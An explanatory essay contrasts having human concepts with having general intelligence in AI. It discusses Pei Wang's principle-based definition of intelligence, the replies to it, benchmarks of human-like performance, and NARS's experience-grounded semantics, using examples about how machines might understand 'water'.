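# The difference between having human concepts and having general intelligence in AI

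## What a concept is and what general intelligence is

People usually judge how intelligent an artificial intelligence (AI) system is by asking it questions or giving it tasks described in their own words. Either way, they assume the system groups things roughly as they do, but it may not. A system could attach a concept that no person has to the word "water" and still learn and reach goals across many kinds of task. Another could use every common word as people use it and be good for little besides conversation. Having human concepts and having general intelligence are therefore different properties, at least in principle, and researchers disagree about how far a real machine can have one without the other.

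Suppose a machine runs a household. It mends the pump, keeps the accounts, and last month learned to nurse a sick goat, which nobody had prepared it to do. A visitor asks how much water there is in the kitchen. Most people would glance at the jug and the kettle and say two or three litres. The machine says about ninety litres, counting the water in the bodies of the two people by the sink, which makes up most of the total.

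The arithmetic is correct, because an adult's body holds about forty litres of water, but no person would answer like this. The machine may have failed to think, since a child would have done better, or it may think well enough but mean something else by "water". One answer can't show which explanation is right. To work out what evidence could, it helps to distinguish the word from the concept it expresses, the things it applies to, and people's beliefs about those things.

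### Words, concepts, things and beliefs

A concept, in the sense used here, is what a system uses to group things and draw inferences about them. The ordinary concept of water groups rain, lakes and the contents of a jug, and lets a person infer that water will quench thirst and ruin a book. A word is only a sound or a string of letters, so an English speaker can attach this concept to "water" and a French speaker to "eau". The long dispute over what "artificial intelligence" means is also about a concept. The computer scientist Pei Wang remarks in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* that the dispute would hardly change if the field had called itself "computer intelligence", or if everyone argued in another language.

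The things a word applies to are distinct from the concept a speaker associates with it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a tradition that treats meaning as a mapping from expressions to sets, so that "yellow" is mapped to the set of yellow things, while other theorists ground meaning in concepts, perception and action. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment, summarised in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms* (2021), describes a planet with a liquid that has all the familiar surface properties of water but is not H2O. Philosophers of language have mostly judged that this liquid is not water, although it fits the description that competent speakers have in mind. Many philosophers have concluded that knowing what a speaker has in mind is not enough to know what the speaker's word applies to.

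People's beliefs about things can change while their word for those things still refers to them. Putnam also imagined a discovery that all cats are robots controlled from Mars. He held that people would go on calling them cats, and would be right to, but would have lost a belief about cats. Concepts are harder to separate from beliefs than this example suggests, because a concept consists partly of the inferences it supports. There is no agreed point at which a change in belief becomes a change of concept. Someone who learns that tap water conducts electricity has gained a belief, but someone who starts to count every living body as a quantity of water, in every conversation, has arguably changed concepts.

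Several things could have gone wrong in the kitchen. The machine may share the visitor's concept of water but wrongly believe that the visitor wants the total amount of H2O, in which case one correction should fix the mistake. It may instead use "water" for H2O wherever it is found. It would then count the H2O in the milk and the tomatoes, give the same sort of answer tomorrow, and still know which tap to open for a thirsty guest. Or it may reason badly, in which case its answers to further questions will be inconsistent.

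The everyday concept of water is less tidy than the chemical one. Malt (1994) asked people to judge how much H2O there was in various liquids, some of which are called water and some of which are not. Neither the presence of H2O nor its proportion accounted well for which liquids people call water. Participants judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%, even though people call salt water "water" and don't call tea that. Ratings of typicality and similarity suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also matter. The four experiments in *Water Is Not H2O* involved 159 undergraduates, which is a narrow sample, but the results cast doubt on the idea that ordinary speakers define water as chemists do.

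The linguist Noam Chomsky offered a case in which chemical composition does not decide whether something is water. Someone has dumped tea into a reservoir that supplies a tap, perhaps to purify the water. Chomsky argued that a cup filled from the tap contains water, even if a chemist could not tell the liquid from tea made in the usual way. *Many a slip between cup and lip*, a review in Times Higher Education, called this a "linguistic illusion" and blamed a non-standard definition of water. Malt's results lend Chomsky some support, since source is among the factors she found.

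"Human concepts" therefore has to mean the groupings and inferences that people typically attach to their words, allowing for differences between people and cultures. Wang (2004), in *Experience-Grounded Semantics*, says that no two people have identical conceptual systems, and that they understand one another as well as they do because they share a world. He adds that "bird" may never mean to a computer what it means to a person, but that it would be chauvinism to conclude that the word means nothing to the computer.

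### General intelligence and skill

General intelligence can be provisionally defined as the ability to learn and to reach goals across many kinds of task and environment, including unfamiliar ones. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) similarly defines intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and calls it more general when it covers a broader range of goals and environments. Wang defines intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, which emphasizes how a system copes with situations it was not prepared for.

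General intelligence is different from skill at a single task, however great. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not use its ability outside chess. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that a self-driving car could not submit a legal move if someone held a chessboard in front of its camera, and that the best chess program could not find its way to city hall.

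Defenders of artificial general intelligence mean a system that could learn any intellectual task a human can do, even if it doesn't have every skill already. A writer in The Hinternet who had argued that such intelligence is impossible later conceded that he had attacked the wrong definition. A general system need not already know Karakalpak, a Turkic language of Central Asia, but it must be able to learn it. For the same reason, the goat is better evidence of the household machine's generality than the accounts are.

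A person's skill is often a fair guide to their ability to learn. Wang explains that this is because people are born with similar abilities, so whoever solves more problems has probably learned better. The inference fails for computers, because an engineer can build or train a system that does well on an IQ test but cannot do or learn anything else. Chilson and Schwitzgebel note that language models already score above the human average on such tests, but they do not accept this as proof of human-level general intelligence.

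On this definition, generality comes in degrees and has no natural upper limit. People do badly in the deep sea and in interstellar space, and cannot sense electric fields in water as some fish do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that any list of tasks that reduces general intelligence to one number will be arbitrary, and that using the tasks people happen to favour is anthropocentric. They ask why apes are not the standard. A defender of the human standard can reply that if every weighting of tasks is arbitrary, the human one at least has a purpose, since people will live with AI systems and need to know how they perform at the things people care about. It is harder to say whether a formal measure could avoid both arbitrary and human-centred choices.

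### Human-level and human-like

A machine can perform as well as people without performing the way they do. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) calls a system human-level if it matches or exceeds human accuracy on a task, and human-like if its errors, uncertainty and spread of answers resemble those of a human population. A program that solves mathematical problems correctly by methods foreign to human thought is human-level but not human-like. A program may also be human-like despite lower accuracy, if it makes the mistakes people make and hesitates where they do. Wang's reasoning program NARS comes close to this. By his account, it has little built-in problem-solving skill, and it reproduces several well-known human fallacies because it works under similar limits of time and knowledge.

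Ying and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how easily a test of one property can be mistaken for a test of the other. They took 30 items from each of nine AI benchmarks on topics such as irony, morality and inferring what other people think. Each item had a single official answer. They gave the items to 117 people, in 2,685 trials, and on average people agreed with the official answer 69.7% of the time. When the task was to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, agreement fell to 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the benchmark labelled the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but participants rated its supportiveness at 69.4 out of 100 on average.

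A system with a perfect score on that task would disagree with these participants more often than it agreed with them. The participants moved sliders instead of choosing an option, which may explain some of the gap. But using sliders does little to explain why the average rating for a remark fell on the opposite side from its label.

Ying and colleagues borrow a scheme from the vision scientist David Marr, who distinguished the problem a system solves, the representations and steps it uses to solve it, and the physical material that carries them out. A system can resemble people at one of these levels and not the others, so one that gives the same answers as people may reach them differently. If a machine has agreed with people about "water" on every question so far, it may have the human concept, or it may have something else that will lead it to disagree with them about whether the contents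 of a tomato are water.

### How people came into the names

The phrase "artificial intelligence" dates from 1955, when John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and others proposed a summer meeting at Dartmouth College. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) traces the goal of human-level machine intelligence at least that far back. Alan Turing had asked in 1950 whether a machine could pass as human in written conversation, though Erika Johnson of the University of California San Diego points out that he did not use the term "artificial general intelligence".

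The founders of AI did not all compare machines with people in the same way, as the statements Wang compiles show. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used people to set the range of general intelligence, writing in 1976 that by general intelligent action they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". McCarthy treated people as one kind of problem-solver, writing in 1988 of methods that a problem calls for whether the solver is a human, a Martian or a computer program.

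On Wang's account, ambitious early projects, such as Newell and Simon's General Problem Solver, fell short of their declared goals, and most of the field turned to practical problems and single functions. "AI" came to mean that more modest work, so those who still wanted a machine comparable to the human mind needed another label. Between 2004 and 2007, Minsky, Nils Nilsson and McCarthy all published under the heading of "human-level AI". Nilsson proposed measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines could do acceptably.

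The word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) contrasts with "narrow" and doesn't mention humans, but definitions of AGI often do. According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Ben Goertzel popularised the term in 2007, at Shane Legg's suggestion, for a system able to solve general problems "in the same sense that a human can". By 2015 Goertzel was writing that the concept isn't inherently tied to any particular human characteristics, and that researchers focus on the human level because it gives them a more concrete target. OpenAI's 2018 charter still describes AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, and in 2025 Google DeepMind described it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks.

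These definitions all compare performance, and none mentions concepts. They still bring in some human concepts, because most jobs involve taking instructions from people. A machine that reports ninety litres of water in a kitchen would fail as a waiter unless it learned what customers mean by "water". But it could learn that the way a person learns a foreign language, and keep its own concept for its own purposes.

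Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so whoever defines it has already chosen which behaviour is worth having. If they are right, a definition that doesn't refer to people wouldn't be neutral either.

### The two claims

Intelligence does not require human concepts, so the household machine could be generally intelligent even if its concept of water never matches ours. Using words as humans do also does not establish intelligence. A machine that talked about water exactly as the visitor does might still be unable to learn to nurse the goat. Whether either machine is conscious is a separate question.

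A person can hold one of these claims and reject the other. Turing allowed that a machine might think very differently from us, but he took success in his conversation game as good enough evidence of thinking. Someone else may believe that a machine can pick up human usage without much intelligence, and also that no mind can achieve much in this world without groupings such as water, tool and promise.

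Wang opposes measuring intelligence against people, but he accepts that any definition of intelligence must apply to a normal human being. Both sides therefore treat people as a clear example of intelligence and disagree about whether they are also the standard for judging other systems. The answer affects whether existing AI counts as generally intelligent. In a commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that generally intelligent artificial systems already exist by reasonable standards, provided one avoids anthropocentric bias, which is judging a system by human standards without a reason for applying them (reported in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). A reader who thinks human concepts are essential could reject this conclusion because the same systems make strange errors. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that strange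 errors alone do not rule out general intelligence, since people have it and still fall for optical illusions.

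## Defining intelligence by its principles rather than by resemblance to people

Anyone who takes people as the clearest example of intelligence still has to say how a machine should resemble them. It might have a brain like a person's, talk like a person, solve the same problems, or learn from its own experience as people do. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang expresses these possibilities in one notation and argues that the resemblance that matters is in how the machine learns.

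Wang describes any agent, human or machine, by three streams: its percepts P (everything that reaches it through senses or other inputs), its internal states S, and its actions A. A human H has the streams P_H, S_H and A_H, and a computer C has P_C, S_C and A_C. Defining AI means saying what makes C similar to H, and Wang finds five answers in the field. In the table, ≈ means "is similar to", capital letters stand for whole streams, and small letters stand for single items, at moment i in the computer's life and moment j in the human's.

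| Type | Condition | A system that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | P_C ≈ P_H, S_C ≈ S_H, A_C ≈ A_H | A detailed simulation of a human brain |
| Behaviour | P_C ≈ P_H, A_C ≈ A_H | A program that nobody can tell from a person in conversation |
| Capability | p_C,i ≈ p_H,j and a_C,i ≈ a_H,j | A Go program that finds the moves a professional would find |
| Function | a_C,i = f_C(p_C,i), a_H,j = f_H(p_H,j), f_C ≈ f_H | A speech recogniser that hears the words a person would hear |
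| Principle | A_C = F_C(P_C), A_H = F_H(P_H), F_C ≈ F_H | NARS, if it works as Wang intends |

### Five kinds of resemblance

A simulated brain given the same input as a person should pass through the same states and behave the same way. Brain-modelling projects such as Blue Brain belong to the structure type. Artificial neural networks do not, because their designers took inspiration from the brain without trying to copy it. Wang objects that the structure type treats one example of intelligence as the definition. He compares this with flight. An engineer can reasonably try to build a machine that flies or one that flies as a bird does, but an engineer who confuses the two goals will reject good designs because they don't look like birds.

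The behaviour type drops the requirement about internal states, and its familiar test is Turing's conversation game. People disagree about whether language models already pass it. In *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, the philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2025) describes people who believe the models have passed but disagree about whether the models are intelligent. Wang objects to the standard itself. He argues that human behaviour depends on biology, evolution and culture as well as intellect, so nobody could expect a visitor from another planet to pass.

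Under the capability type, someone has to choose which problems count. If every problem counts, AI is just another name for using computers. If a problem counts only when human minds alone can solve it, it stops counting as soon as a program solves it. People also don't usually call a program intelligent if it finds the right answer by trying every possibility.

The function type requires a machine to get from problems to solutions as a person would across a whole class of problems, though the particular problems may differ. AI textbooks divide the field by function, with separate chapters on searching, reasoning, learning and planning. Wang finds this type less centred on people than the structure and behaviour types. But he thinks it has split the field into parts that are hard to join, because researchers built them on incompatible assumptions.

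Wang compares the five types to views of Mount Lu, which the Chinese poet Su Shi (1037–1101) described as looking like a range from one direction and a cliff from another. The types are different views of the same thing rather than parts that could later be assembled into a whole, so a machine built to match one may not match the others. A perfect brain simulation, for instance, would not guarantee human behaviour, which also depends on a human body and past.

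### The same principles and a different life

The principle type of definition compares computers and humans by the rule that leads from experience to behaviour. This rule, F, takes everything an agent has perceived and returns everything it does, whereas the small f of the function type takes one problem and returns one solution. Two agents with the same F will behave alike if they have had similar experiences. But if the computer's experience, P_C, differs from the human's, P_H, then their behaviour, F(P_C) and F(P_H), will usually differ too. Under this definition, we should therefore expect an intelligent machine with a non-human life to do non-human things.

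Suppose F includes the simple rule "do whatever has worked best after a given signal". A pupil has heard a bell before lunch every day for years. A shipyard machine has heard a similar bell whenever a crane was about to swing overhead. If the bell rings while both are in a school corridor, the pupil walks towards the canteen and the machine backs against the wall. An observer scoring their behaviour would mark the machine wrong, although it applied the same rule as the pupil. After some weeks of bells without cranes, the machine should stop backing away, and that change would be better evidence of a shared F than its first reaction.

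The household machine that counted ninety litres of water in the kitchen might be a similar case. Perhaps it spent its first year on a dry farm whose owners used "water" to mean all the moisture they had to budget for in crops, animals and people. A person with the same history might have given the same answer.

Different experience can lead to the same behaviour, since F can return the same action for many histories. A clerk and a machine that learned arithmetic from different examples should both say that 7 + 5 is 12. Language models have learned from a vast amount of human writing, so their percepts overlap with those of a literate person, and we should expect some overlap in how they use words. But the amount of overlap doesn't measure intelligence under the principle-based definition. Wang accepts that a machine might be clever enough to pass as human, but he doesn't think this is the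 natural way for it to show its intelligence.

### Adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources

The condition F_C ≈ F_H doesn't specify what F is. Wang proposes that intelligence is the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Knowledge is sufficient for a problem if the system knows a perfect procedure for solving it, and resources are sufficient if the system has what that procedure needs, mainly time.

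Wang developed this definition by contrasting intelligence with computation. To solve a problem by computation, a programmer specifies which output belongs to each input, finds an algorithm that produces it, and runs the algorithm on each case. This method fails if nobody can specify the outputs, nobody knows an algorithm, or the algorithm would take too long. People face such problems all the time and still manage, and he takes "intelligence" to refer to this ability.

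A system in this position has to meet three requirements:

- It must be finite. Its speed and memory are roughly constant, so it has to manage them and not merely use them up.
- It must work in real time. New tasks can arrive at any moment, each with a deadline or some degree of urgency, and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes late.
- It must be open. It has to deal with any task or information that arrives in a form it can take in, even if the information contradicts its beliefs or the task exceeds its skills.

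The household machine faced all three when the goat fell ill. The task was new to it, the goat couldn't wait while it studied all of veterinary medicine, and any time it spent on the goat was time it couldn't spend on the accounts.

No system can guarantee a correct or optimal answer under these conditions, because the future may differ from the past and the system may not examine every relevant possibility. Wang therefore counts an adjustment as adaptive if the system's past experience supports it, even if the world then changes and the adjustment makes things worse. He also restricts the term "adaptation" to changes within one system's lifetime, which excludes the evolution of a species.

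In his view, the opposite of intelligence is a fixed ability, such as instinct in animals or computation in computers. A fixed ability is usually simpler and more efficient in a stable environment, while neither instinct nor intelligence works in a completely unpredictable one. Intelligence has the advantage when the environment changes slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

In NARS, which applies this definition, Wang built in the rules of inference and the routines that divide the program's time among its tasks. Its beliefs, goals and skills come mostly from experience, and new experience can revise them. The program may answer the same question differently later because it has since learned something or given priority to other beliefs.

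### Human, artificial and general

Wang concludes that people should distinguish the concepts of human intelligence, artificial intelligence, and intelligence in general, which covers both. "General" here describes the concept, whereas in "artificial general intelligence" it describes the range of tasks that a system can learn. His requirement of openness connects the two uses.

He starts by observing that people already discuss intelligence in animals, groups and possible extraterrestrials. Anyone who finds such discussions meaningful has accepted that intelligence can take non-human forms, so a definition shouldn't exclude those forms. It shouldn't include everything either, because most people don't consider a sorting program intelligent.

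Definitions from psychology are a poor guide to the general concept of intelligence. Psychologists use "intelligence" mainly to study how people differ from one another, so their definitions can leave out what all people share, such as a finite brain, limited time and unexpected problems. A definition that also covers computers has to include these conditions, because programmers often design software as if time were unlimited and every task known in advance.

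The choice of definition also affects what it would mean for a machine to surpass people. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, machines can become more intelligent than people as their set grows. Wang argues that, on the principle-based definition, a machine may be more powerful than people at some problems but will remain comprehensible because it follows principles people already understand. The claim that it will remain comprehensible is doubtful. By his own formula, behaviour depends on experience (P) as well as principles (F), so someone who knew the principles perfectly could still fail to understand a machine whose experience was too vast or too foreign to follow.

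### Replies to Wang

The *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published several replies in 2020. In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, Stone (2020), a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, defends a "big tent" in which many working definitions coexist. Stone prefers to define AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by how people sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies typically work quite differently. Breadth may well be an advantage in defining a field of research, but this definition provides no way to decide whether a particular machine is intelligent, which is what Wang wants from a definition.

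Stone's complaint about exactness is harder to dismiss. Wang had borrowed four requirements for a good definition from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap: similarity to ordinary usage, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. Stone objects that "adapt to its environment" doesn't imply anything about beliefs, tasks or problems, and that readers need two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient" means. Even then, readers must judge for themselves how well a system has to handle a surprising task to count as open to it.

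Stone also notices that the capability type seems to cover only programs that match human performance. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat leading Go professionals, sometimes chose moves that no professional would have chosen. Wang clearly means to include such programs, since he says machines could outdo people by this standard, but his formula requires a similar solution to a similar problem. He could repair it by requiring a solution at least as good as the human one.

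Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, agree that coping with insufficiency is a mark of intelligence, but want task success to count for more. They worry that the definition excludes two kinds of intelligent agent. A "Resilient Expert" has so much knowledge and so many backup methods that it rarely faces insufficiency. Bees, for example, navigate by landmarks, the sun, polarised light on overcast days, and keeping track of their speed and direction. A "Fragile Genius" achieves something impressive but copes badly with uncertainty, like a composer of dazzling symphonies who can't reliably get food or clothes. Crosby and Shevlin think that most people are Fragile Geniuses, because without their culture and technology they would struggle to find food or treat an injury.

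Wang defines intelligence as a capacity, so experts who could adapt still count as intelligent when they have no need to. The bee is harder to classify because some of its navigation is learned. He would call any inborn part instinct, however well it works, because evolution supplied it. But bees also learn landmarks during their lives, and he could count that learning as a modest form of intelligence.

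Giving weight to success again raises the question of who chooses the tasks. The achievements that Crosby and Shevlin mention include symphonies, quantum mechanics, aeronautical engineering and Baked Alaska, all of which people admire. Ignoring success is also a problem, because a system that always made sensible adjustments but failed at everything would still count as adaptive, and few people would call it intelligent.

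Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, objects that Wang has defined intelligence but not artificial intelligence. He proposes defining AI as "computational cognition", the study of how far computation can account for cognition, whether human or not. He also doubts that intelligence and computation are as different as Wang suggests. AI researchers have always relied on heuristics, and Rapaport considers a heuristic to be an algorithm that solves a different problem, with a solution good enough for the original one.

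Wang grants that each step NARS takes follows an algorithm, but he claims that the steps combine differently every time, so no repeatable algorithm leads from a type of question to its answer. Yet he also describes an agent as a function from experience to behaviour, and a fixed program could compute such a function even if its answer to the same question kept changing. An intelligent machine could therefore be an ordinary computer running an ordinary program, as Rapaport would expect. This weakens Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation, but people and machines could still share principles of intelligence.

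### One species and no shared experience

Principles of intelligence can replace people as the standard only if they do more than describe people. Crosby and Shevlin credit Wang with treating humans as examples of intelligence and not as its only judges. Still, relying on one main example can mislead. Someone who had studied only birds might conclude that flight requires a wing moving through air. That principle is a better guide than feathers and leads to the aeroplane, but it excludes the hot-air balloon. Similarly, revising beliefs in response to evidence might be only one of several ways to be intelligent.

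Wang has a partial answer, because he derives some human traits from working conditions that animals and groups also face, such as limited capacity and unexpected events. Forgetting, for example, helps any system cope with too little time and space, and NARS forgets for that reason. The argument is more convincing for the conditions than for the particular rules of inference in NARS. Xu (2024), in *What is Meant by AGI?*, defines general intelligence as adaptation to open environments with limited resources and according to certain principles, and identifies the principles as the source of controversy. Researchers could accept this definition and still disagree about F. Some also reject the conditions, as in AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power.

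Finding out whether a machine and a person share F is also difficult because the input to F is a whole life, and no person and machine have had the same one. This rules out the usual way to compare two functions, which is to give them the same input and see whether the outputs agree. Observing one person and one machine gives only the output of F_H for one P_H and the output of F_C for a different P_C. Countless pairs of functions fit those two observations, some alike and some not, so when the machine does something odd, the cause could be its principles or its past.

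Researchers can study a machine in ways they can't study a person. They can restart a copy of the machine with a different history, or read its rules if someone has written them down, as with NARS. Nobody has a full account of the rules by which people learn.

Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, suggests comparing systems by how quickly their problem-solving scores rise over time. A conventional program never improves, so its rate of improvement is zero. In most machine learning, the rate is positive during training and then falls towards zero. For a system that never stops adapting, Wang treats the rate as roughly constant. He calls the score at a given time skill and regards the rate of improvement as closer to intelligence, so a robot and a person with very different skills could still be compared by how they improve.

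The rate of improvement is easier to observe than F but less informative, because two agents could improve equally fast by different principles. The rate also depends on what each agent already knows. For example, a chess player will probably pick up a new board game faster than an equally able person who has never played one. Wang accepts that any choice of test problems introduces bias, and that each test provides evidence but doesn't settle the question. He expects NARS to be easier to compare with people than with most AI systems, because both NARS and people adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. This is plausible, but it assumes some of the similarity that the comparison should establish.

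### What has changed since 2019

In 2019 Wang wrote that deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, had trouble learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. He also thought it unsuited to tasks other than learning a single mapping from inputs to outputs. This was a fair description of the systems at the time. Crosby and Shevlin, who were more hopeful about the approach, acknowledged that a network sometimes forgets everything it has learned, and that research on continual learning was at an early stage.

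The biggest change since then has been in openness. People can give a language model almost any task they can put into words, including tasks its developers never planned for, and the model can use new facts and instructions within a conversation. In *Fundamental Limitations of Large Language Models in Reasoning*, a 2025 talk, Wang still argued that such models have basic limits, but he granted that they solve many problems that usually demand human reasoning. He also observed that a model may fail at a problem it had solved if the problem is changed slightly, and that a new version usually fixes some of the old failures.

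Developers make most of those fixes by training a new version. A conversation does not normally alter the network, so the model loses whatever it picked up unless some other component stores it. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) still lists gaining new knowledge without destroying old knowledge, and changing oneself when the environment changes, among the unsolved problems on the way to AGI. Much of Wang's criticism about continuous learning therefore still applies, though most of his doubts about range no longer do.

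Wang conceded in 2019 that most people would not believe in a principle-based definition until a system built on one was widely recognized as intelligent. His own system, NARS, has not been. *Scope and Boundary*, a page from his course on NARS, lists language, mathematics, perception and movement, self-control, and integration with deep learning as work still to be done. Some of this work has begun. *From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (2026) presents 1,000 reasoning problems in English for translation into the formal language of NARS. The researchers checked the problems by running them in a version of the program. They follow the style of an existing logic benchmark, so they test much less than the unrestricted range of tasks that Wang's definition requires a system to face.

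## How a system's experience gives its words their meaning

Two machines that reason by the same principles but have different histories should come to use some words differently. Wang explains this with his theory of experience-grounded semantics, in which a term's meaning for a system lies in how the system's experience has related that term to others. He developed the theory for NARS, so its definitions are exact enough to calculate with.

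### How a term enters NARS

NARS stores what it learns as statements in a formal language, Narsese. The basic statement has the form S → P, which Wang reads roughly as "S is a kind of P". He calls this relation inheritance. Every term inherits from itself, and if raven → bird and bird → animal, then raven → animal.

Suppose the term "bird" has never appeared in the program's experience. It means nothing to the program, although it means plenty to the person at the keyboard. Then the statement bird → animal arrives. "Bird" now has a relation to another term and therefore, on Wang's account, a meaning, though a thin one. If raven → bird arrives next, "bird" gains an example. Wang calls the terms that fall under a term T its extension, and the terms that T falls under its intension:

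extension of T = {x | x → T}

intension of T = {x | T → x}

The meaning of a term consists of its extension and its intension. After the statements raven → bird and bird → animal, the extension of "bird" contains "raven" and its intension contains "animal". A new statement changes the meaning of both its terms, so raven → bird also adds "bird" to the intension of "raven".

The program also creates relations by inference. If it knows that ravens are birds and that ravens are black, its induction rule concludes very tentatively that birds are black. A white swan would then count against this conclusion. The program would have linked "bird" to blackness, and then weakened that link, without anyone telling it what colour birds are.

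The program can also combine terms into compounds, such as "swimming bird". A compound's meaning comes at first from its parts, but experience can add relations that the parts don't explain. Wang therefore only partly accepts the principle that the meaning of a phrase follows from the meanings of its words.

A term's meaning also changes with the task. NARS rarely has time to use every relation it has stored for a term, so it prioritizes those that have been useful before or that suit the current task. During a fire, such a system would use the link between "water" and putting out flames, and at dinner it would use the link to drinking. Wang distinguishes this current meaning from the term's general meaning in the long run.

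### Objects or experience

Logicians usually give a formal language its meaning differently, in a tradition that began with Alfred Tarski. They describe a domain of objects and the relations among them, which they call a model, and map each term to something in that domain. This approach is called model-theoretic semantics. "Water" means whatever the mapping assigns to it, and "water is drinkable" is true if the model contains the corresponding fact. Wang's *A Show of Two Semantics* illustrates the contrast with a flower in a pot. On the model-theoretic view, "flower" means the flower itself, while on Wang's view the word gets its meaning from its relations to terms such as "plant" and "blossom".

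Wang objects that a model shows what the words mean to us, not to the program, which may have no access to the model. An engineer could remap "water" to sulphuric acid without changing how the program runs. A model also has to be complete, consistent and fixed, while experience is partial, often contradictory and always growing. Wang accepts the model-theoretic approach for mathematics, where people want abstract results they can apply to many domains. He uses it inside NARS for mathematical knowledge and for the variables in the inference rules.

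The remapping argument is also a problem for Wang. An engineer could replace "water" with "grumf" throughout the program's experience, and its inferences would keep the same pattern. Wang answers that a term's shape is arbitrary but its relations are not. This explains why the program treats "bird" differently from "animal", but not what makes "bird" about birds, because a few relations can fit many parts of the world. For instance, raven → bird → animal has the same pattern as rose → flower → plant.

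### Counting evidence

Experience is often mixed, so NARS attaches two numbers to each statement. For S → P, positive evidence consists of examples of S that are also examples of P, and properties of P that S also has. Negative evidence consists of examples of S that are not examples of P, and properties of P that S lacks. If w+ is the amount of positive evidence and w is the total amount, then

f = w+ / w

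c = w / (w + k)

The first number, f, is the frequency, or the share of the evidence that is positive. The second, c, is the confidence, which depends on how much evidence there is so far relative to a constant amount of future evidence, k. Wang sets k to 1 by default. He gives both formulas in his 2004 paper and in his lecture notes, *NARS as an AGI*.

In Wang's example, bird → animal enters the program with f = 1 and c = 0.8. With k = 1, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to w = 4, so the program treats the statement as if it had passed four tests out of four. The program may not have run any tests. A user may have typed in the numbers, or the program may have derived them from other beliefs.

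Wang (2011) argues that a single degree of belief lacks the information needed to revise it. Someone who has seen 9 black ravens out of 10 and someone who has seen 900 out of 1,000 both have a frequency of 0.90, but their confidence is 0.91 and 0.999 respectively. If each then sees a white raven, the first person's frequency falls to 0.82, while the second's barely changes.

In NARS, only things that the system already groups under "water" can be examples for or against "water is drinkable". In standard predicate logic, "all water is drinkable" is equivalent to "nothing undrinkable is water". A bottle of bleach supports the second sentence, so it seems to support the first as well. The philosopher Carl Hempel described this paradox using ravens. In NARS, the two sentences have the same negative evidence but different positive evidence, and bleach has no direct bearing on the first. The system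 must therefore be able to tell what counts as water before it can collect any examples.

### The robot and the buoy

A household robot and an ocean buoy could run the same version of NARS, with k = 1. The robot might test 20 samples of water from taps and jugs and find 18 drinkable, while the buoy might test 20 samples from the sea near a river mouth and find only 2 drinkable. Neither would have any other evidence about whether water is drinkable.

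| | Drinkable (w+) | Tested (w) | Frequency (f) | Confidence (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 18 | 20 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Buoy | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| Pooled | 20 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |

If someone asks whether water is drinkable, the robot will say yes and the buoy will say no, with equal confidence. Neither has made a mistake; their answers differ because they applied the same rules to different experience.

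If the machines exchange records, they can pool their evidence with the revision rule, which NARS uses to combine evidence from separate parts of its experience. The result is more confident than either original belief but less useful to both machines. The robot would do badly if it assumed that water from any tap was as likely to be salty as fresh. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, another set of notes, Wang warns that high confidence makes a belief less sensitive to new evidence but doesn't bring it closer to reality. The 40 samples are also a poor guide to the world's water, most of which is salty. The machines would do better to form two narrower concepts, one for tap water and one for seawater, and keep the evidence for each separate.

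The two machines would also reason differently about the kind of water each hasn't encountered. Wang's deduction rule multiplies the frequencies of its two premises to get the frequency of the conclusion, then multiplies that result by both confidences to get the new confidence. Suppose the robot accepts as certain that seawater is a kind of water. It will conclude that seawater is drinkable, with f = 0.90 and c = 0.86, as if it had tested six samples of seawater, and might offer some to a sailor. If the buoy accepts as certain that tap water is a kind of water, it gets f = 0.10 but only c = 0.10, equivalent to about a tenth of one test, because the rule draws a strong conclusion only if both premises are largely positive.

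In Wang's theory, a belief about water is part of what "water" means to the system, so the robot and the buoy differ in both their concepts of water and their beliefs about it. It still matters whether they also disagree about what counts as water. If the robot would count the buoy's samples as water, the two machines group the same things together and disagree about one property, which most people would call a difference in belief. If the robot wouldn't count brine as water, they also group things differently, and the pooled figure mixes evidence about two subjects. The test results alone can't show which is the case.

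In his online book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang argues that systems with incompatible sensors may have few concepts in common even if they operate in the same place. For example, a buoy that detected only salinity and movement might group brine with tears, and a rough sea with an earthquake. Wang would not consider the buoy less intelligent for this, because he thinks intelligence depends on how a system's concepts relate to its experience.

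### If every belief affects meaning

Wang's theory resembles meaning holism, a family of views in philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), holists think that a change in the meaning of one term changes the meanings of all the others. Many reach this view by identifying a word's meaning with the inferences people draw from it. These inferences connect "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala", "koala" to "Australia", and so on through the whole language.

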